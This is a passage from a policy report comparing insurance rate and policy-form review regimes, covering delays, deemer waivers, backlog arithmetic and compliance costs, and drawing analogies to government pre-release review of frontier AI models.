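California's voters adopted prior approval in November 1988 by passing Proposition 103. The measure also ordered the 20 percent cut in rates, required a discount for good drivers, and made insurers base car insurance prices mainly on driving record, miles driven and years of experience. Insurers fought the cut in court and eventually paid more than $1 billion in refunds. Three months before the vote, the state's supreme court had ended most lawsuits in which accident victims accused another driver's insurer of handling their claims unfairly, which also reduced insurers' costs.

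Because so much changed at once, the later price record is hard to interpret. The Consumer Federation of America credits the proposition for the unusually small rise in California's car insurance rates up to 2005, while insurers credit the fall in claims. Both may be partly right, because a regulator who reviews every rate can make insurers pass on savings they might otherwise keep for a while. But that argument is about the size of the price cut, and it doesn't show that customers benefited because rates were reviewed before insurers used them.

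California's home insurance market has fared worse. According to Insurance Business' *Is Oklahoma about to walk into the insurance trap California has been trying escape?* (2026), seven of the state's twelve largest home insurers have restricted sales or left since 2022. Potential claims on the FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort, have tripled to $458 billion, and the plan holds only $200 million in cash. From 2018 to 2022, California had the largest gap of any state between the rates insurers calculated they needed and the rates officials approved.

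California had required prior approval for more than 30 years before this retreat, although the trade magazine blames that requirement. Wildfire losses had grown, while the state's rules kept insurers from using catastrophe models, which simulate future disasters, or passing on the cost of reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Those restrictions could have kept prices too low even if the regulator had answered every filing in a day. Slow approvals, which averaged more than eight months in 2024, made the problem worse. California has since begun to allow catastrophe models and reinsurance costs while keeping prior approval. If insurers return, that will suggest the limits on prices mattered more than the requirement to wait.

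### States that loosened their rules

South Carolina, New Jersey and Massachusetts were among the five states with the strictest car insurance regulation in the 1980s, and all three later loosened it. Each changed its pricing restrictions or residual market at about the same time.

| State and year | Change in review | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, 1999 | From prior approval to flex rating with a 7 percent band | The state began closing its residual pool and let insurers turn drivers away |
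| New Jersey, 2003 | Prior approval stayed, with faster decisions on small changes | The state relaxed its limit on profits and began phasing out the duty to accept nearly all drivers |
| Massachusetts, 2008 | From rates set by the state to rates filed by each insurer | The state replaced its residual pool, but still banned several pricing factors |

In South Carolina, many insurers entered the market, and the residual market shrank from more than a fifth of drivers to almost none. The new filing rule doesn't account for all of this change, because the state also stopped requiring insurers to accept nearly every applicant and share the pool's losses. Those requirements had kept insurers away.

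New Jersey is the most useful of the three cases because it kept prior approval. National insurers entered the market, including GEICO in 2004, and premiums fell over the next few years, although they were also falling nationally. The state had made it easier for insurers to earn a profit and choose their customers, which seems to have been enough to attract them even though they still needed permission to change their prices.

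Massachusetts also gained national competitors, including Progressive and GEICO, and average premiums fell in the first year. But the state-set rates were already falling before the reform. Under the old system, the state set prices itself rather than just reviewing them in advance, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if a state moved from prior approval to file and use.

Illinois shows that a car insurance market can work for a long time without regulators approving rates. Its rating law lapsed in 1971, and the state has kept many insurers and a very small residual market. But Illinois was never among the strictest states, so its experience can't show how quickly a tightly controlled market would recover.

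### Separating the timing of review from its strictness

Most of this evidence does not separate the effect of when officials review a price from the effect of how far they hold it down. Oh and colleagues' strictness score includes both, along with bans on catastrophe models and other pricing information. Their instrument predicts the same overall strictness, and prices at a state border reflect every difference between the two regulators. These methods can show that strict regulation shifts costs to other states, but they cannot show that reviewing prices after use instead of before would stop this shift.

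Insurers may also seek approval earlier than the law requires. Practitioners told Oh and colleagues that refunding customers after a rejected increase is prohibitively expensive, so insurers typically ask for approval in advance even where the law lets them raise rates before review. If so, a switch to use and file might change little for large increases. An AI developer could similarly ask for an early opinion because withdrawing a model that customers already depend on would cost more than waiting.

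The best attempt to separate the effects of price caps and prior approval is still the Canadian study by Kelly and colleagues, in which price caps enlarged the residual market and prior approval had no clear effect. New Jersey's experience is consistent with that finding, though it is only one state.

Louisiana's move from prior approval to file and use in January 2025 could provide better evidence. But the state also made it easier for home insurers to drop long-standing customers, and later in 2025 it strengthened the commissioner's power to reject excessive rates. If insurers return, it could be because they no longer have to wait for approval or because they can now choose their customers more freely.

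Oklahoma is moving in the opposite direction and may provide a cleaner test. Its insurers can now raise rates before notifying the state. A law signed in May 2026 will require them, from July 1, 2027, to file at least 30 days before raising rates in competitive markets and 60 days before in other markets. According to Insurance Business, the commissioner, Glen Mulready, considers current rates justified by the state's losses and doesn't expect the law to address what is driving rates up. If he and his successors keep to that view, the law's main effect will be to delay increases. The test will still be imperfect because the law also lets the department publish proposed increases on its website, and the state is paying homeowners up to $10,000 to strengthen their houses against wind and hail.

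## Filing records on delay, objections and backlog

Researchers can measure how long rate reviews take because state filing records show when an insurer submitted a rate and when the regulator finished with it. Reviews have become slower on average since 2010, but review times differ between states by much more than that slowdown. The type of filing law a state has does not reliably predict its speed. Some file-and-use states take months longer to finish a review than states that require approval in advance.

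### Slower reviews since 2010

The average time from an insurer's request to approval rose from 39 days in 2010 to 54 in 2023 for car insurance, according to the Insurance Research Council. The share of filings in which regulators approved less than the insurer requested rose from 17 to 27 percent. The Council's *Rate Regulation in Homeowners Insurance* (2025) reports that the average time for home insurance rose from 44 days in 2010 to 63 in 2024, and the share of filings approved for less than requested rose from 22 to 33 percent.

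The Insurance Research Council's *Regulatory Delays and Disparities Challenge the Homeowners Insurance Market* (2025) attributes some of the industry's losses on home insurance to slow approvals. Insurance companies and their associations fund the council, but its figures come from filings that regulators collect, so the funding is more of a concern for its interpretation than for its counts. The explanation is plausible when costs are rising, because an insurer keeps charging the old price while it waits. But rising costs also lead insurers to request larger price increases, which reviewers have more reason to question. Losses and delays would then rise together even if the delays caused few of the losses.

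The number of car insurance filings stayed close to 10,200 a year, so it can't explain the slower reviews. Home insurance filings increased by 3.3 percent a year from 2018 to 2024, or about 21 percent in total. More complicated filings or a shortage of reviewers could have slowed reviews for both types of insurance.

### Approval times and legal labels

The actuarial consulting firm Milliman (2025) calculated average approval times for each state. The table shows its car insurance figures for the year to June 2025 next to the rules in the NAIC chart, which the states last reviewed in August 2025.

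| State | Rule for car insurance | Average days to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | File and use (30 days) | 9 |
| West Virginia | Prior approval, 60-day deemer | 24 |
| Tennessee | Prior approval, 30-day deemer and a possible 30-day extension | 36 |
| Virginia | File and use | 44 |
| Alabama | Prior approval, 30-day deemer | 46 |
| Washington | Prior approval, 30-day deemer and a possible 15-day extension | 89 |
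| Colorado | File and use (30 days) | 138 |
| New York | Prior approval, deemer of up to 45 days | 159 |
| Texas | File and use | 170 |
| Maryland | Prior approval, or file and use in competitive lines, both with a 30-day deemer | 203 |
| California | Prior approval, 60-day deemer and an outer limit of 180 days | 234 |

The national average was 67 days. California was slow, as prior-approval states are usually expected to be, but Alabama also requires prior approval and took a fifth as long. Texas, a file-and-use state where insurers don't need approval, took almost four times as long as Alabama. Colorado, also a file-and-use state, averaged 592 days in 2021, more than any other state in Milliman's table in any year since 2019.

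Wisconsin's label is also doubtful. NAIC lists the state under file and use, but PropertyCasualty360 describes a rule under which insurers file within 30 days after a rate takes effect, which is use and file. Wisconsin's nine-day average may not involve much review. Where a state doesn't formally approve rates, Milliman counts a status such as "filed" or "acknowledged" as approval, so the time it reports can cover anything from a full actuarial review to little more than confirming receipt.

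Milliman attributes the differences between states to staffing, the use of outside reviewers, local politics and "desk rules," which are requirements that a department applies but doesn't publish. A legislature can change a filing law without changing any of these.

### What a long review costs under each rule

The Texas Department of Insurance's *Property and Casualty Rate Reviews* explains that an insurer in Texas can charge a filed rate from its effective date. The department's actuaries may still be reading the filing at that point. Under the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Commissioner Action Concerning Rate Filing Not Yet in Effect*, the commissioner normally has until the effective date or 30 days after filing, whichever comes first, to reject a new rate. The commissioner can still reject a rate later, as in other file-and-use states.

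Suppose the insurer wants to raise its $1,000 premium by 8 percent, but a full review would find only 5 percent justified. It has 100,000 customers on one-year policies, which renew evenly through the year.

- In Texas, if the new price starts on the day of filing and the review takes 170 days, about 46,600 customers renew at $1,080 before it ends. Each pays $30 too much, a total of $1.4 million.
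- In California, if the review takes 234 days, about 64,100 customers renew at $1,000 before it ends. Each pays $50 less than the justified price, which costs the insurer $3.2 million.

The delay favors the insurer in Texas and its customers in California. In the earlier calculation of what a month of waiting is worth, a longer review means more days of exposure if the product is already in use and more days of waiting if it isn't. If the office reading AI evaluation results were understaffed, a flawed model would stay in use longer under the EU Code, while a sound one would be kept off the market under Anthropic's June framework.

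Real insurers can reduce both effects. A California insurer that expects a long wait can file early, although its claims data will then be older when the rate takes effect. Practitioners told Oh and colleagues that insurers often seek approval before they have to. If so, a slow review in Texas may also hold back some large increases.

### Why the sources disagree

ZestyAI's *How Long Does It Take to Get a P&C Rate Filing Approved?* (2026) covers 20,183 car, home and commercial property insurance filings that regulators approved in the year to May 8, 2026. Its median approval time for car insurance is 33 days, half of Milliman's national average. ZestyAI sells software for preparing filings, so it benefits if insurers worry about delay.

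The two figures are compatible because a few very slow filings can raise an average without affecting the median. If a state approves nine filings in two days each and a tenth in 400 days, the median is two days and the average is about 42. The median is more useful to an insurer planning an ordinary filing, while the average is a better measure of the total waiting across the system.

For home insurance in California, the sources give the following figures.

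| Source | Period | Measure | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance Research Council | 2024 | Average | 321 |
| Milliman | 2024 | Average | 299 |
| Milliman | Year to June 2025 | Average | 293 |
| ZestyAI | Year to May 2026 | Median | 197 |

The sources also include different filings. Milliman's car insurance figures cover motorcycles and recreational vehicles. ZestyAI leaves out filings that change only rules or policy wording, but keeps those that rearrange prices without changing the overall level.

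Both count only approved filings, and Milliman assigns each one to the year of its approval. A state that stops approving filings can therefore look normal until it starts again, and then look slow while it clears the backlog. ICLE's *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation* says that California approved no car insurance rate filings from May 2020 until October 2022, though more than three-quarters of the state's car insurers had asked for an increase. Milliman's average for California in 2021 was 197 days, lower than in 2019. That average may reflect motorcycles and other vehicles the freeze didn't cover, and it leaves out the insurers still waiting for a decision on cars.

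The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, opposes California's system and has accepted money from companies with a stake in the debate. But the freeze it describes is a reminder that a long delay isn't always a staffing problem. An elected commissioner may prefer to leave an unpopular increase pending if they don't want to approve it and can't easily justify refusing it.

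### Objections and withdrawals

Regulators objected to 44 percent of the filings in ZestyAI's count. They sent more than 35,000 objection letters, about four for each filing they objected to. They objected to just over half of the home and car insurance filings, 34 percent of the commercial property filings, and every home insurance filing in California.

ZestyAI reports that an objection adds a median of 38 days. For car insurance filings, the median was 9 days without an objection and 52 with one. These figures compare different filings, and reviewers presumably object more often to large or complicated ones, which would have taken longer anyway. The totals also include the insurer's response time, so the regulator isn't responsible for all of the delay.

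Filings that drew no objection are better evidence of backlogs, because disputes didn't delay them. Among these filings, the median commercial property filing took 124 days in Maryland, compared with 7 nationally, and the median car filing in New York took 71 days. Much of that time was probably spent waiting for someone to read the filing.

Some objections concern missing paperwork, such as a state checklist or a table showing the largest and smallest price changes. In more than 20 states, the most common subject of car insurance objections is the statistical support for the factors that determine each driver's price. ZestyAI argues that better preparation would prevent many objections, and it uses the same argument to sell its software. The time these questions take does not show whether they lead to better rates.

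Regulators rarely end a dispute by formally disapproving a filing. The Texas Department of Insurance reviewed 2,078 rate filings in 2025 and asked for more information on 81 percent of them. It disapproved none, but it rejected 81 for technical reasons, such as filing under the wrong line of business. Insurers withdrew another 126, or 6 percent, and the other 1,871 stood or received approval.

The department says that some insurers withdraw filings because they need more time to answer questions or want to file a different rate, and that it asks others to withdraw because their filings break the rules. If an insurer withdraws a filing after five months and regulators approve a new version in one month, the approval data show a one-month review. Nationwide, withdrawals rose from 2.9 percent of home insurance filings in 2010 to 3.9 percent in 2024, according to the Insurance Research Council,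 so approval times may understate the increase in delay.

### How deadlines stop binding

Deemer provisions are supposed to prevent long reviews. Washington's statute gives the commissioner 30 days to reject a filing, or 45 with notice of an extension. If the deadline always ran from submission and nobody could extend it further, no approval could take more than 45 days, but the state's average for car insurance filings is 89. The averages in New York and Maryland exceed those states' deadlines by even more.

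A regulator can get more time to review a filing by counting the deadline from a later date. California's 60 days run from the public notice of a filing, not from its submission. AAIS, an insurance advisory organization, explains that the state treats an application as received only once it has all the required information.

The insurer can also waive its right to a decision by the deadline. In Texas, where policy wording needs approval, the rule in Justia's *Request for Deemer Period Waiver* lets an insurer do this for policy wording by written notice and later withdraw the waiver.

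In California, waivers became routine. The Los Angeles Times' *State regulators will fast-track reviews of rate hikes sought by home insurers* (2024) reports that when a review approached 60 days, the insurance department would ask the insurer to waive the deadline, then request further waivers of 30 days at a time. People on opposite sides of the debate agree on this. Consumer Watchdog, the group behind Proposition 103, wants to keep strict review, but its executive director also said that the department routinely obtained waivers and that a review could take more than two years, according to the Bay Area News Group's *Newsom’s plan to accelerate rate hikes*.

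Insurers agreed to waive the deadline because refusing left them worse off. Lehmann and Adams (2024), in *The Questionable Value of California's Rate Intervenors*, explain that if an insurer refused, the department could approve the rate or call a formal hearing, and it always called the hearing. The judges work inside the department, and the commissioner can reject or change their findings. An insurer that waived the deadline could expect a decision in about six months, while a hearing would take at least a year. A hearing also suspends the usual 180-day limit. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code*, if the hearing begins within the 180 days, the deadline becomes the end of that period or 100 days after the parties submit the case, whichever is later.

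Wawanesa, a car insurer, waived the deemer for a filing it made in December 2021, then reactivated it to try to enforce the deadline. The department called a hearing, and the rate was approved in March 2023, 15 months after the filing.

A review deadline therefore protects a company only to the extent that the company can safely refuse to extend it. OpenAI's proposed time limit for CAISI would be harder to stretch, because CAISI couldn't threaten a developer with a hearing or a rejection. A time limit would be easier to stretch if the government had a veto, because officials who ran out of time could make a developer choose between a longer review and a refusal.

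### California's attempt to catch up

California's average review time for home insurance rate filings rose from 157 days in 2013–2019 to 293 in 2020–2022, according to Lehmann and Adams. In *Revisions to Department Review of Complete Rate Applications* (2024), the California Department of Insurance concedes that reviews have overrun the legal deadlines since 1988. It blames incomplete applications, the complexity of some filings, and intervenors. Intervenors are outside parties, mostly consumer groups, that can challenge a rate and recover their costs from the insurer. The department says some of them join late or repeat its own questions.

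The number of filings doesn't seem to be the main cause of delay. From 2018 to 2022, California ranked 49th for home insurance and 50th for car insurance in filings per company, by ICLE's count. Delay may reduce that number, since an insurer with one request pending has little reason to make another. The threshold for hearings increases it. An intervenor can force a hearing on a personal-lines increase of about 7 percent or more, so many insurers ask for less than they need. An insurer that needs 14 percent could file for 6.9 percent twice, giving the department two reviews instead of one.

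In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a law that would have required faster decisions, but it stalled when Consumer Watchdog objected. The insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, then announced a similar timetable under his existing powers. The department would aim to finish in 60 days and could take two 30-day extensions if it explained in writing what remained unresolved. After 120 days, it would give the insurer its own estimate of a lawful rate.

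Suppose the department estimates 5 percent for the 8 percent filing. The insurer has 10 days to accept or reject the estimate. Because the insurer asked for more than 7 percent, it also needs the written consent of any intervenor that has petitioned for a hearing. If the insurer rejects the estimate, the review continues in 30-day extensions with no final deadline.

Each side expected the estimate to favor the other. Rex Frazier, who heads an insurers' trade group, said regulators "can low ball that," while Jamie Court of Consumer Watchdog feared that it would give insurers too much. Court also pointed out that intervenors have 45 days to apply and the commissioner has 15 more to admit them, so the first 60 days can pass before an intervenor starts work.

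The timetable depended on software to stop insurers from submitting incomplete applications. The department introduced the new intake process at a webinar in August 2025 and was still building a web portal for applications (Baysinger, Duchene and colleagues, 2025, *California Department of Insurance Hosts Webinars*). It sent new rules for intervenors to the state's Office of Administrative Law in April 2026 (Nadig, Zayac and Yoon, 2026, *The California Department of Insurance Submits Its Final Proposal*).

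The first results are good but cover few filings. In the California Department of Insurance's *2025 Annual Report of the Commissioner* (2026), Lara says that regulators approved all but one of the successful filings under his new home and commercial property program in less than 120 days. Only two of those approvals came before the end of 2025. The days are counted from public notice, and pending filings are left out. ZestyAI's median for car insurance in California was 246 days for the year to May 2026, counted from submission. The faster timetable had evidently not reached most car insurers by then.

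### Why small overloads cause long waits

Review times can rise sharply even when the workload barely changes. Suppose an office can finish an average of 10 filings a month and takes them in order of arrival. If the filings arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula gives the average time each one spends in the office, including the review itself:

average time in months = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

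If an office can review 10 filings a month and 8 arrive, the average time a filing spends there is 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half a month. With 9.5 arrivals, it is two months. The same model gives the number of filings in the office and the share that miss a one-month deadline.

| Arrivals a month | Average time | Average number in the office | Share taking more than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 months | 1 | 1% |
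| 8 | 0.5 months | 4 | 14% |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 | 37% |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 | 61% |
| 9.9 | 10 months | 99 | 90% |

In every row, reviewing a filing takes an average of three days, and the rest of the time is waiting. Waits grow because reviewers can't save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one. An office with plenty of spare time recovers quickly from a busy week, but one near capacity is still behind when the next busy week comes. If filings arrive faster than the office can review them, the backlog keeps growing. With 12 arrivals a month, it grows by two filings a month.

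The formula suggests how car insurance reviews could take 40 percent longer even though insurers filed no more often. In the office with 8 arrivals a month, a drop in capacity from 10 filings a month to 9.4 would be enough. An extra round of questions on some filings could reduce capacity that much. Texas may illustrate the effect of more arrivals. The Texas Department of Insurance reviewed 20 percent more rate and rule filings in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2019 (3,465, up from 2,879). Over about the same period, Milliman's average review time for car insurance there rose from 87 to 185 days. The comparison is only suggestive, because the department's count covers all property and casualty lines and the pandemic disrupted those years.

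A small increase in capacity has a similarly large effect. If the office with 9.5 arrivals a month could finish 11 filings instead of 10, the average time would fall from two months to 20 days. A long backlog need not be permanent. Colorado's average fell from 592 days in 2021 to 101 days in the first half of 2025.

The earlier estimate for CAISI was about two frontier models a month. If it could evaluate three a month, the average evaluation would take one month, and 37 percent would miss a 30-day limit. To finish 95 percent on time, it would need capacity for five a month. About 60 percent of the time, its evaluators would then have no model to test, which a budget office might see as waste. Advance notice of releases would let CAISI plan its work and need less spare capacity, but it would need more if competing developers tended to release models in the same week.

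## Company records on new products and compliance costs

The release of a frontier model is closer to an insurer's form filing than to a rate filing, because it puts a new product on the market. In a form filing, an insurer sends the state the wording of a policy, while a rate filing usually changes the price of an existing product. Most of the direct evidence on new insurance products comes from form filings. Strict review appears to delay launches and to raise costs modestly, mainly for insurers with little business in a line of insurance. None of the studies below counts the products that insurers decided not to launch.

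### How states review policy wording

Few customers read an insurance policy's dozens of pages of definitions and exclusions, so states check the wording for them. States may require or ban particular terms, or set a minimum level of coverage. They regulate wording through the same range of regimes as rates, but a state can be strict about wording and relaxed about prices. Liu (2019) calculated in a doctoral dissertation, *Policy Form and Rate Regulation in the Property-Liability Insurance Market*, that an average of 58 percent of the premiums in a line of insurance came from policies whose wording needed prior approval, while only 26 percent came from policies whose rates did.

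NAIC's *Form Filing Methods for Property Casualty* describes each state's rules. Alabama requires prior approval for personal lines, with at least 30 days' notice and a possible 30-day extension, but allows file and use for commercial lines so that those policies reach the market sooner. Alaska lets insurers choose between prior approval and file and use, but they must specify which.

Twenty-two states dropped prior approval of policy wording for at least one line of insurance between 1992 and 2014, according to Liu. Wisconsin went from requiring it in 14 lines to requiring it in one. Illinois required it in none, yet its insurance department reviewed 28,926 property and liability form filings in 2014 without making insurers wait for approval.

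### Time from filing to launch

Around 2001, insurers and regulators agreed that launching a new product nationally took too long. Insurance Journal's *IIAA Urges State Reforms to Boost Speed-to-Market* (2001) reports that a trade group for independent agents told Congress that approval for a national launch often took two years or more. In its own testimony, NAIC, the state regulators' association, conceded that introducing new products in all 50 states had historically taken "far too long." That December, an NAIC working group approved a model law that would let insurers use the wording of most commercial policies before filing it with regulators, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Moves Rate & Form Model Forward* (2001).

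The two-year figure doesn't show how much of the delay came from strict rules. Even if each approval is quick, an insurer that needs 50 of them can wait a long time for the last one, and insurers may have spent some of the two years preparing the filings.

Butler's 2002 study of commercial insurance used one national insurer's 1999 records for each state to measure the time between filing a policy's wording and introducing the product. Liu reports that Butler found longer delays in states with stricter rules. Because the data come from a single company, differences between insurers can't explain the result, though other differences between states might.

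The measure itself produces some of the gap, since use and file allows sales before filing. But the finding suggests that this insurer used the freedom looser rules gave it, instead of seeking approval early as insurers often do for large rate increases. The law's label therefore seems to matter more for this insurer's launch dates than for the approval times in state filing records.

Approval times may also affect which customers get a product first. Milliman's *Regulatory insurance intelligence* describes deciding where and when to launch new products as one of the most important uses of data on approval times. If insurers use the data to file last in slow states, customers there will wait longer than the approval time alone would suggest.

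New York kept its approval requirement for life insurance and annuities but tried to shorten the wait. Under its fast track, insurers certified that their wording complied with the rules. ThinkAdvisor's *Certified Filings Promote Speed to Market Initiatives* (2007) reports that about 70 percent of submissions used this route. The state's insurance department rejected many of them, often because of mistakes in the certifications or cover letters, and approved most once insurers had corrected the problems. It then began auditing approved filings for compliance with its actuarial requirements. Insurers had 15 days to answer each letter from the auditors and could face discipline. New York thus did part of its technical review after approval, much as a use-and-file state does.

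### What approval of wording costs insurers

Insurers don't report the cost of regulatory compliance separately but include it in general expenses, along with salaries, rent and advertising. Liu therefore looked at whether general expenses rose when an insurer did more of its business in states that required approval of wording. The data cover 2,813 insurers and 14 lines of insurance from 1992 to 2014. The study also circulated as a working paper with Tyler Leverty, Liu's adviser.

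The lowest of Liu's three main estimates is that an insurer's general expenses would rise by 1 cent per dollar of premiums if it moved all its business in a line from states with looser rules to states with prior approval of wording. The average insurer had 58 percent of a line's premiums in prior-approval states, so its added cost was about 0.6 cents per dollar of premiums. That is about 3.1 percent of general expenses, which averaged 18.7 cents per dollar, or about $265,000 a year for a line with average premiums of $44 million.

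Other comparisons gave different results.

| Comparison | Estimated increase in general expenses from prior approval of wording |
|---|---|
| Each insurer's lines analyzed separately | 3.1% |
| Each insurer analyzed as a whole | 7.2%, weak evidence |
| Personal lines only | 12.6% |
| Commercial lines only | Mostly not significant |
| Lines that an insurer sells in only one state | 3 to 4% in two models, no clear effect in a third |

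The single-state results are especially useful because every dollar of expenses can be matched to the state whose rules applied. The model that showed no clear effect from prior approval of wording followed the same insurer and line over time, mostly as states loosened their rules. This comparison is the most relevant to a legislature considering dropping prior approval, and it gives little reason to expect savings from dropping it for wording. In the same model, prior approval of rates raised expenses by 1.4 cents per premium dollar, or about 7 percent, but strict rate review had no consistent effect on costs in the larger sample.

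To test whether the main result could be a coincidence, Liu also randomly reassigned the strict rules among the states 1,000 times. In the model used for this test, the real rules raised expenses by 1.5 cents per premium dollar, while 99 percent of the random assignments gave less than 0.7 cents, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the random assignments averaged 0.4 cents instead of zero, so part of the estimate may reflect nationwide trends in particular lines of insurance.

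### The burden on small insurers

Liu found a clear increase in costs only where an insurer sold less than about $5 million a year in a line of insurance. This is probably because much of the work is the same for a small product as for a large one. If it costs $50,000 to prepare a policy's wording and answer the reviewer's questions, that is 5 percent of premiums for an insurer that sells $1 million a year, but 0.05 percent for one that sells $100 million.

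This pattern casts doubt on the dissertation's best-known figure, an industry-wide cost of $1.8 billion a year. That figure is roughly $265,000 multiplied by the about 6,850 combinations of insurer and line in the data each year. It applies the average effect to large insurers' premiums, although Liu found no clear effect for large insurers.

The national total of $1.8 billion is implausible if only small lines bear the cost. Even if all 6,850 combinations sold $5 million each in premiums, $1.8 billion would be more than 5 percent of the resulting $34 billion, while the average estimated cost is only 0.6 percent. Liu calls the estimates a lower bound because some states with prior approval are lenient in practice, which would hide part of the cost of strict review. The percentage may be a lower bound for that reason, but the national total would still be implausible.

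New products also start with few customers, so a fixed review cost could discourage even a large insurer from experimenting. This is an inference, because Liu measured the size of an insurer's whole business in a line of insurance, not the size of each product.

The same arithmetic supports lighter paperwork for small frontier AI developers, and California already reserves its heaviest duties for large ones. But a small developer's model could be as dangerous as a large developer's if it had the same abilities, whereas a small insurer's badly worded policy harms only its few customers.

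### Savings from electronic filing

Insurers once had to copy and mail their filings to each state. SERFF, the states' electronic filing system, began in 1998 with eight states, 16 insurers and 294 filings. Between 2007 and 2014, 28 states made it compulsory at different times. *Does Technology Adoption Save Regulatory Compliance Costs?* (Leverty and Liu, 2019) uses those dates to estimate how the requirement affected insurers' expenses.

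Insurers that did at least 64 percent of a line's business in states that require electronic filing had general expenses 5.4 percent lower than insurers with no business in such states. For an average line, that saved about $442,000 a year. Liu's dissertation, completed a few months earlier, had estimated the saving at 4.8 percent. The revised draft also accounted for how much of each insurer's business required prior approval.

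The savings didn't come immediately. Where the requirement covered 10 percent or less of an insurer's business in a line, expenses were about 4 percent higher, although this increase was not statistically significant in one version of the model. Leverty and Liu conclude that insurers had to pay for training and new technology before they could benefit. An insurer that mailed paper filings to most states and filed electronically in a few had to maintain both systems.

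It is clearer that electronic filing saved insurers money than how much it saved. More than 1,400 insurers had signed up for SERFF by the end of 2004, before any state required it, so many of them had little left to change when the requirements came. Leverty and Liu argue that their estimate of the saving is therefore too low. But the early sign-ups also mean that something else may have caused part of the fall in expenses. If insurers in the affected states spent less on advertising or rent for unrelated reasons, those savings would look like a result of electronic filing.

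Still, the study shows how a government might cut the cost of review without changing its timing. Electronic filing worked under both prior-approval and use-and-file rules. AI developers could benefit similarly if California, New York, Illinois and the EU accepted evaluation results in one format, whether or not any of them made developers wait. If only one adopted the format, it might add to developers' work without reducing their costs.

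### One review for many states

The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact goes further than a common format by giving some life insurance and annuity products a single review for many states. In *Perspectives on Insurance Regulation*, Harrington (2006) told the Senate that states had taken steps to streamline approval, including the compact, but that the remaining patchwork of rules put life insurers at a disadvantage against federally regulated companies that sell other ways to save. He was arguing for an optional federal charter for insurers and did not estimate how much the compact had saved.

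Leverty's 2012 study of risk retention groups gives a better idea of what a single review might save. These groups are liability insurers regulated mainly by one state, even if they sell in many. According to the University of Iowa's *UI research*, regulation by many states raises insurers' costs by 26 percent. An ordinary insurer spends an average of $74,500 on compliance when it enters another state, so expanding from one state to 20 would cost about $1.4 million.

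A shared product review would save only part of that money, because the figure covers compliance with all kinds of regulation. The study also concerns how many regulators an insurer has to satisfy, which is a separate question from when they review its products. An insurer could wait for a single approval under a compact, or start selling a product and file with 50 offices afterward. Comparing the compact with ordinary state review would mix the effects of number and timing unless both had the same rules on waiting.

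### Products that never reach the market

In theory, strict regulation may lead to fewer new products. Tennyson argues that insurers have less reason to invest in a market or make it more efficient if they can't predict what prices regulators will allow. But she doesn't report how many products regulation prevented.

Germany ended its review of policy wording in 1994, which might have shown whether the review had limited the variety of policies. *The Effect of Regulation on Insurance Pricing* (Berry‐Stölzle and Born, 2012) studied prices instead. It found that the old rules had not kept prices above competitive levels. After deregulation, prices fell in the most competitive lines and rose in the others, and the two effects offset each other. These results may reflect other changes in those years, because the reform covered the whole country at once. New policies could also have become more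 varied without any change in the average price.

Rules restricting usage-based car insurance, which bases prices on data about how each customer drives, govern what insurers may do, not when they must file. InsuranceNewsNet's *Researcher from University of Chicago Provides Details of New Studies and Findings* summarizes a 2023 article in the Journal of Legal Analysis, which says that California prohibits the tracking technology and other states limit it, largely to protect privacy. The article argues that the technology's benefits, including lives saved, far outweigh the loss of privacy. Even if that is right, moving from prior approval to file and use would not make a prohibited product legal.

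Strict review might also make products more alike. Liu notes that insurers often write one policy to satisfy several states and borrow language from competitors. But a 2011 study by Schwarcz found that the home insurance policies of a state's ten largest insurers differed significantly, although all started from the same template. Nobody can tell from those policies what else the insurers would have offered under looser rules.

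An insurance product that seems to be missing may also have been sold as a security. Butler compared commercial insurance with securities that protect a business against the same losses. A financial group could sell the policy through its insurance company or the security through its investment bank, but only the policy has to go through form review. A researcher who counted only insurance policies would record a lost product even if customers had bought the security.

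Company records could give a better count. A researcher could list the products that one national insurer sells in states with looser rules, find the ones it never filed in strict states, and exclude any that those states prohibit outright. The researcher would still have to judge whether customers lost anything. If an insurer dropped a misleading policy because it expected a rejection, the review protected customers. Liu measured only the costs of strict review and suggests that future research estimate the benefits.

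## What reviewers catch, and what deadlines do to review

Strict review is worthwhile only if reviewers find real problems and something changes as a result. Officials may approve filings regardless of what they contain, or read them too quickly to notice problems. Insurance offers one well-documented case of a reviewer catching a serious mistake, but little evidence about how haste affects review. The best studies of that effect are of drug and patent review.

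### When a review is a formality

A review is a formality if a flawed filing would get the same outcome as a sound one. Outcomes include amendments and withdrawals as well as approvals and rejections.

As the earlier example of abandoned products showed, a high approval rate doesn't prove that a review is a formality. Insurers can also correct a weak filing instead of abandoning it. Suppose offices in three states each receive 100 filings and approve them all. The first office reads none of them. The second finds serious errors in 20 and gets the insurers to correct them before it approves the filings. In the third state, insurers know that officials read closely, so they fix the same kinds of errors before filing. Comparing filed rates with approved ones would identify the second office, but it couldn't distinguish the first from the third.

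Review can be a formality even at an office that looks tough. The office could cut 2 percentage points from every request without reading any of the filings, and insurers would soon learn to ask for 2 points more. The growing share of filings that regulators approve for less than requested is therefore evidence that they resist insurers' requests, but not necessarily that they read the filings carefully.

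A better test would be to have outside actuaries recheck a random sample of approved filings and count the errors the department missed. California once paid for such a recheck, but the filing was already notorious.

### Anthem Blue Cross in 2010

In January 2010 Anthem Blue Cross, California's largest for-profit health insurer, began telling customers who bought their own coverage that their premiums would rise on March 1. The increases went as high as 39 percent and averaged 25 percent for many of its 800,000 individual customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthem Blue Cross withdraws request for rate hikes* (2010). The state could block the increases only if the insurer spent less than 70 percent of premiums on medical claims.

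Steve Poizner, the insurance commissioner, told Insurance Journal (2010) that he ordered an outside review of Anthem's requested rate increase because he was "highly skeptical" of it. Anthem agreed to wait until May 1. The actuary David Axene and three of his staff started the review in mid-February and worked through more than 1,000 pages, according to KFF Health News' *Meet The Actuary Who Unwound Anthem’s Big Rate Increase Request*.

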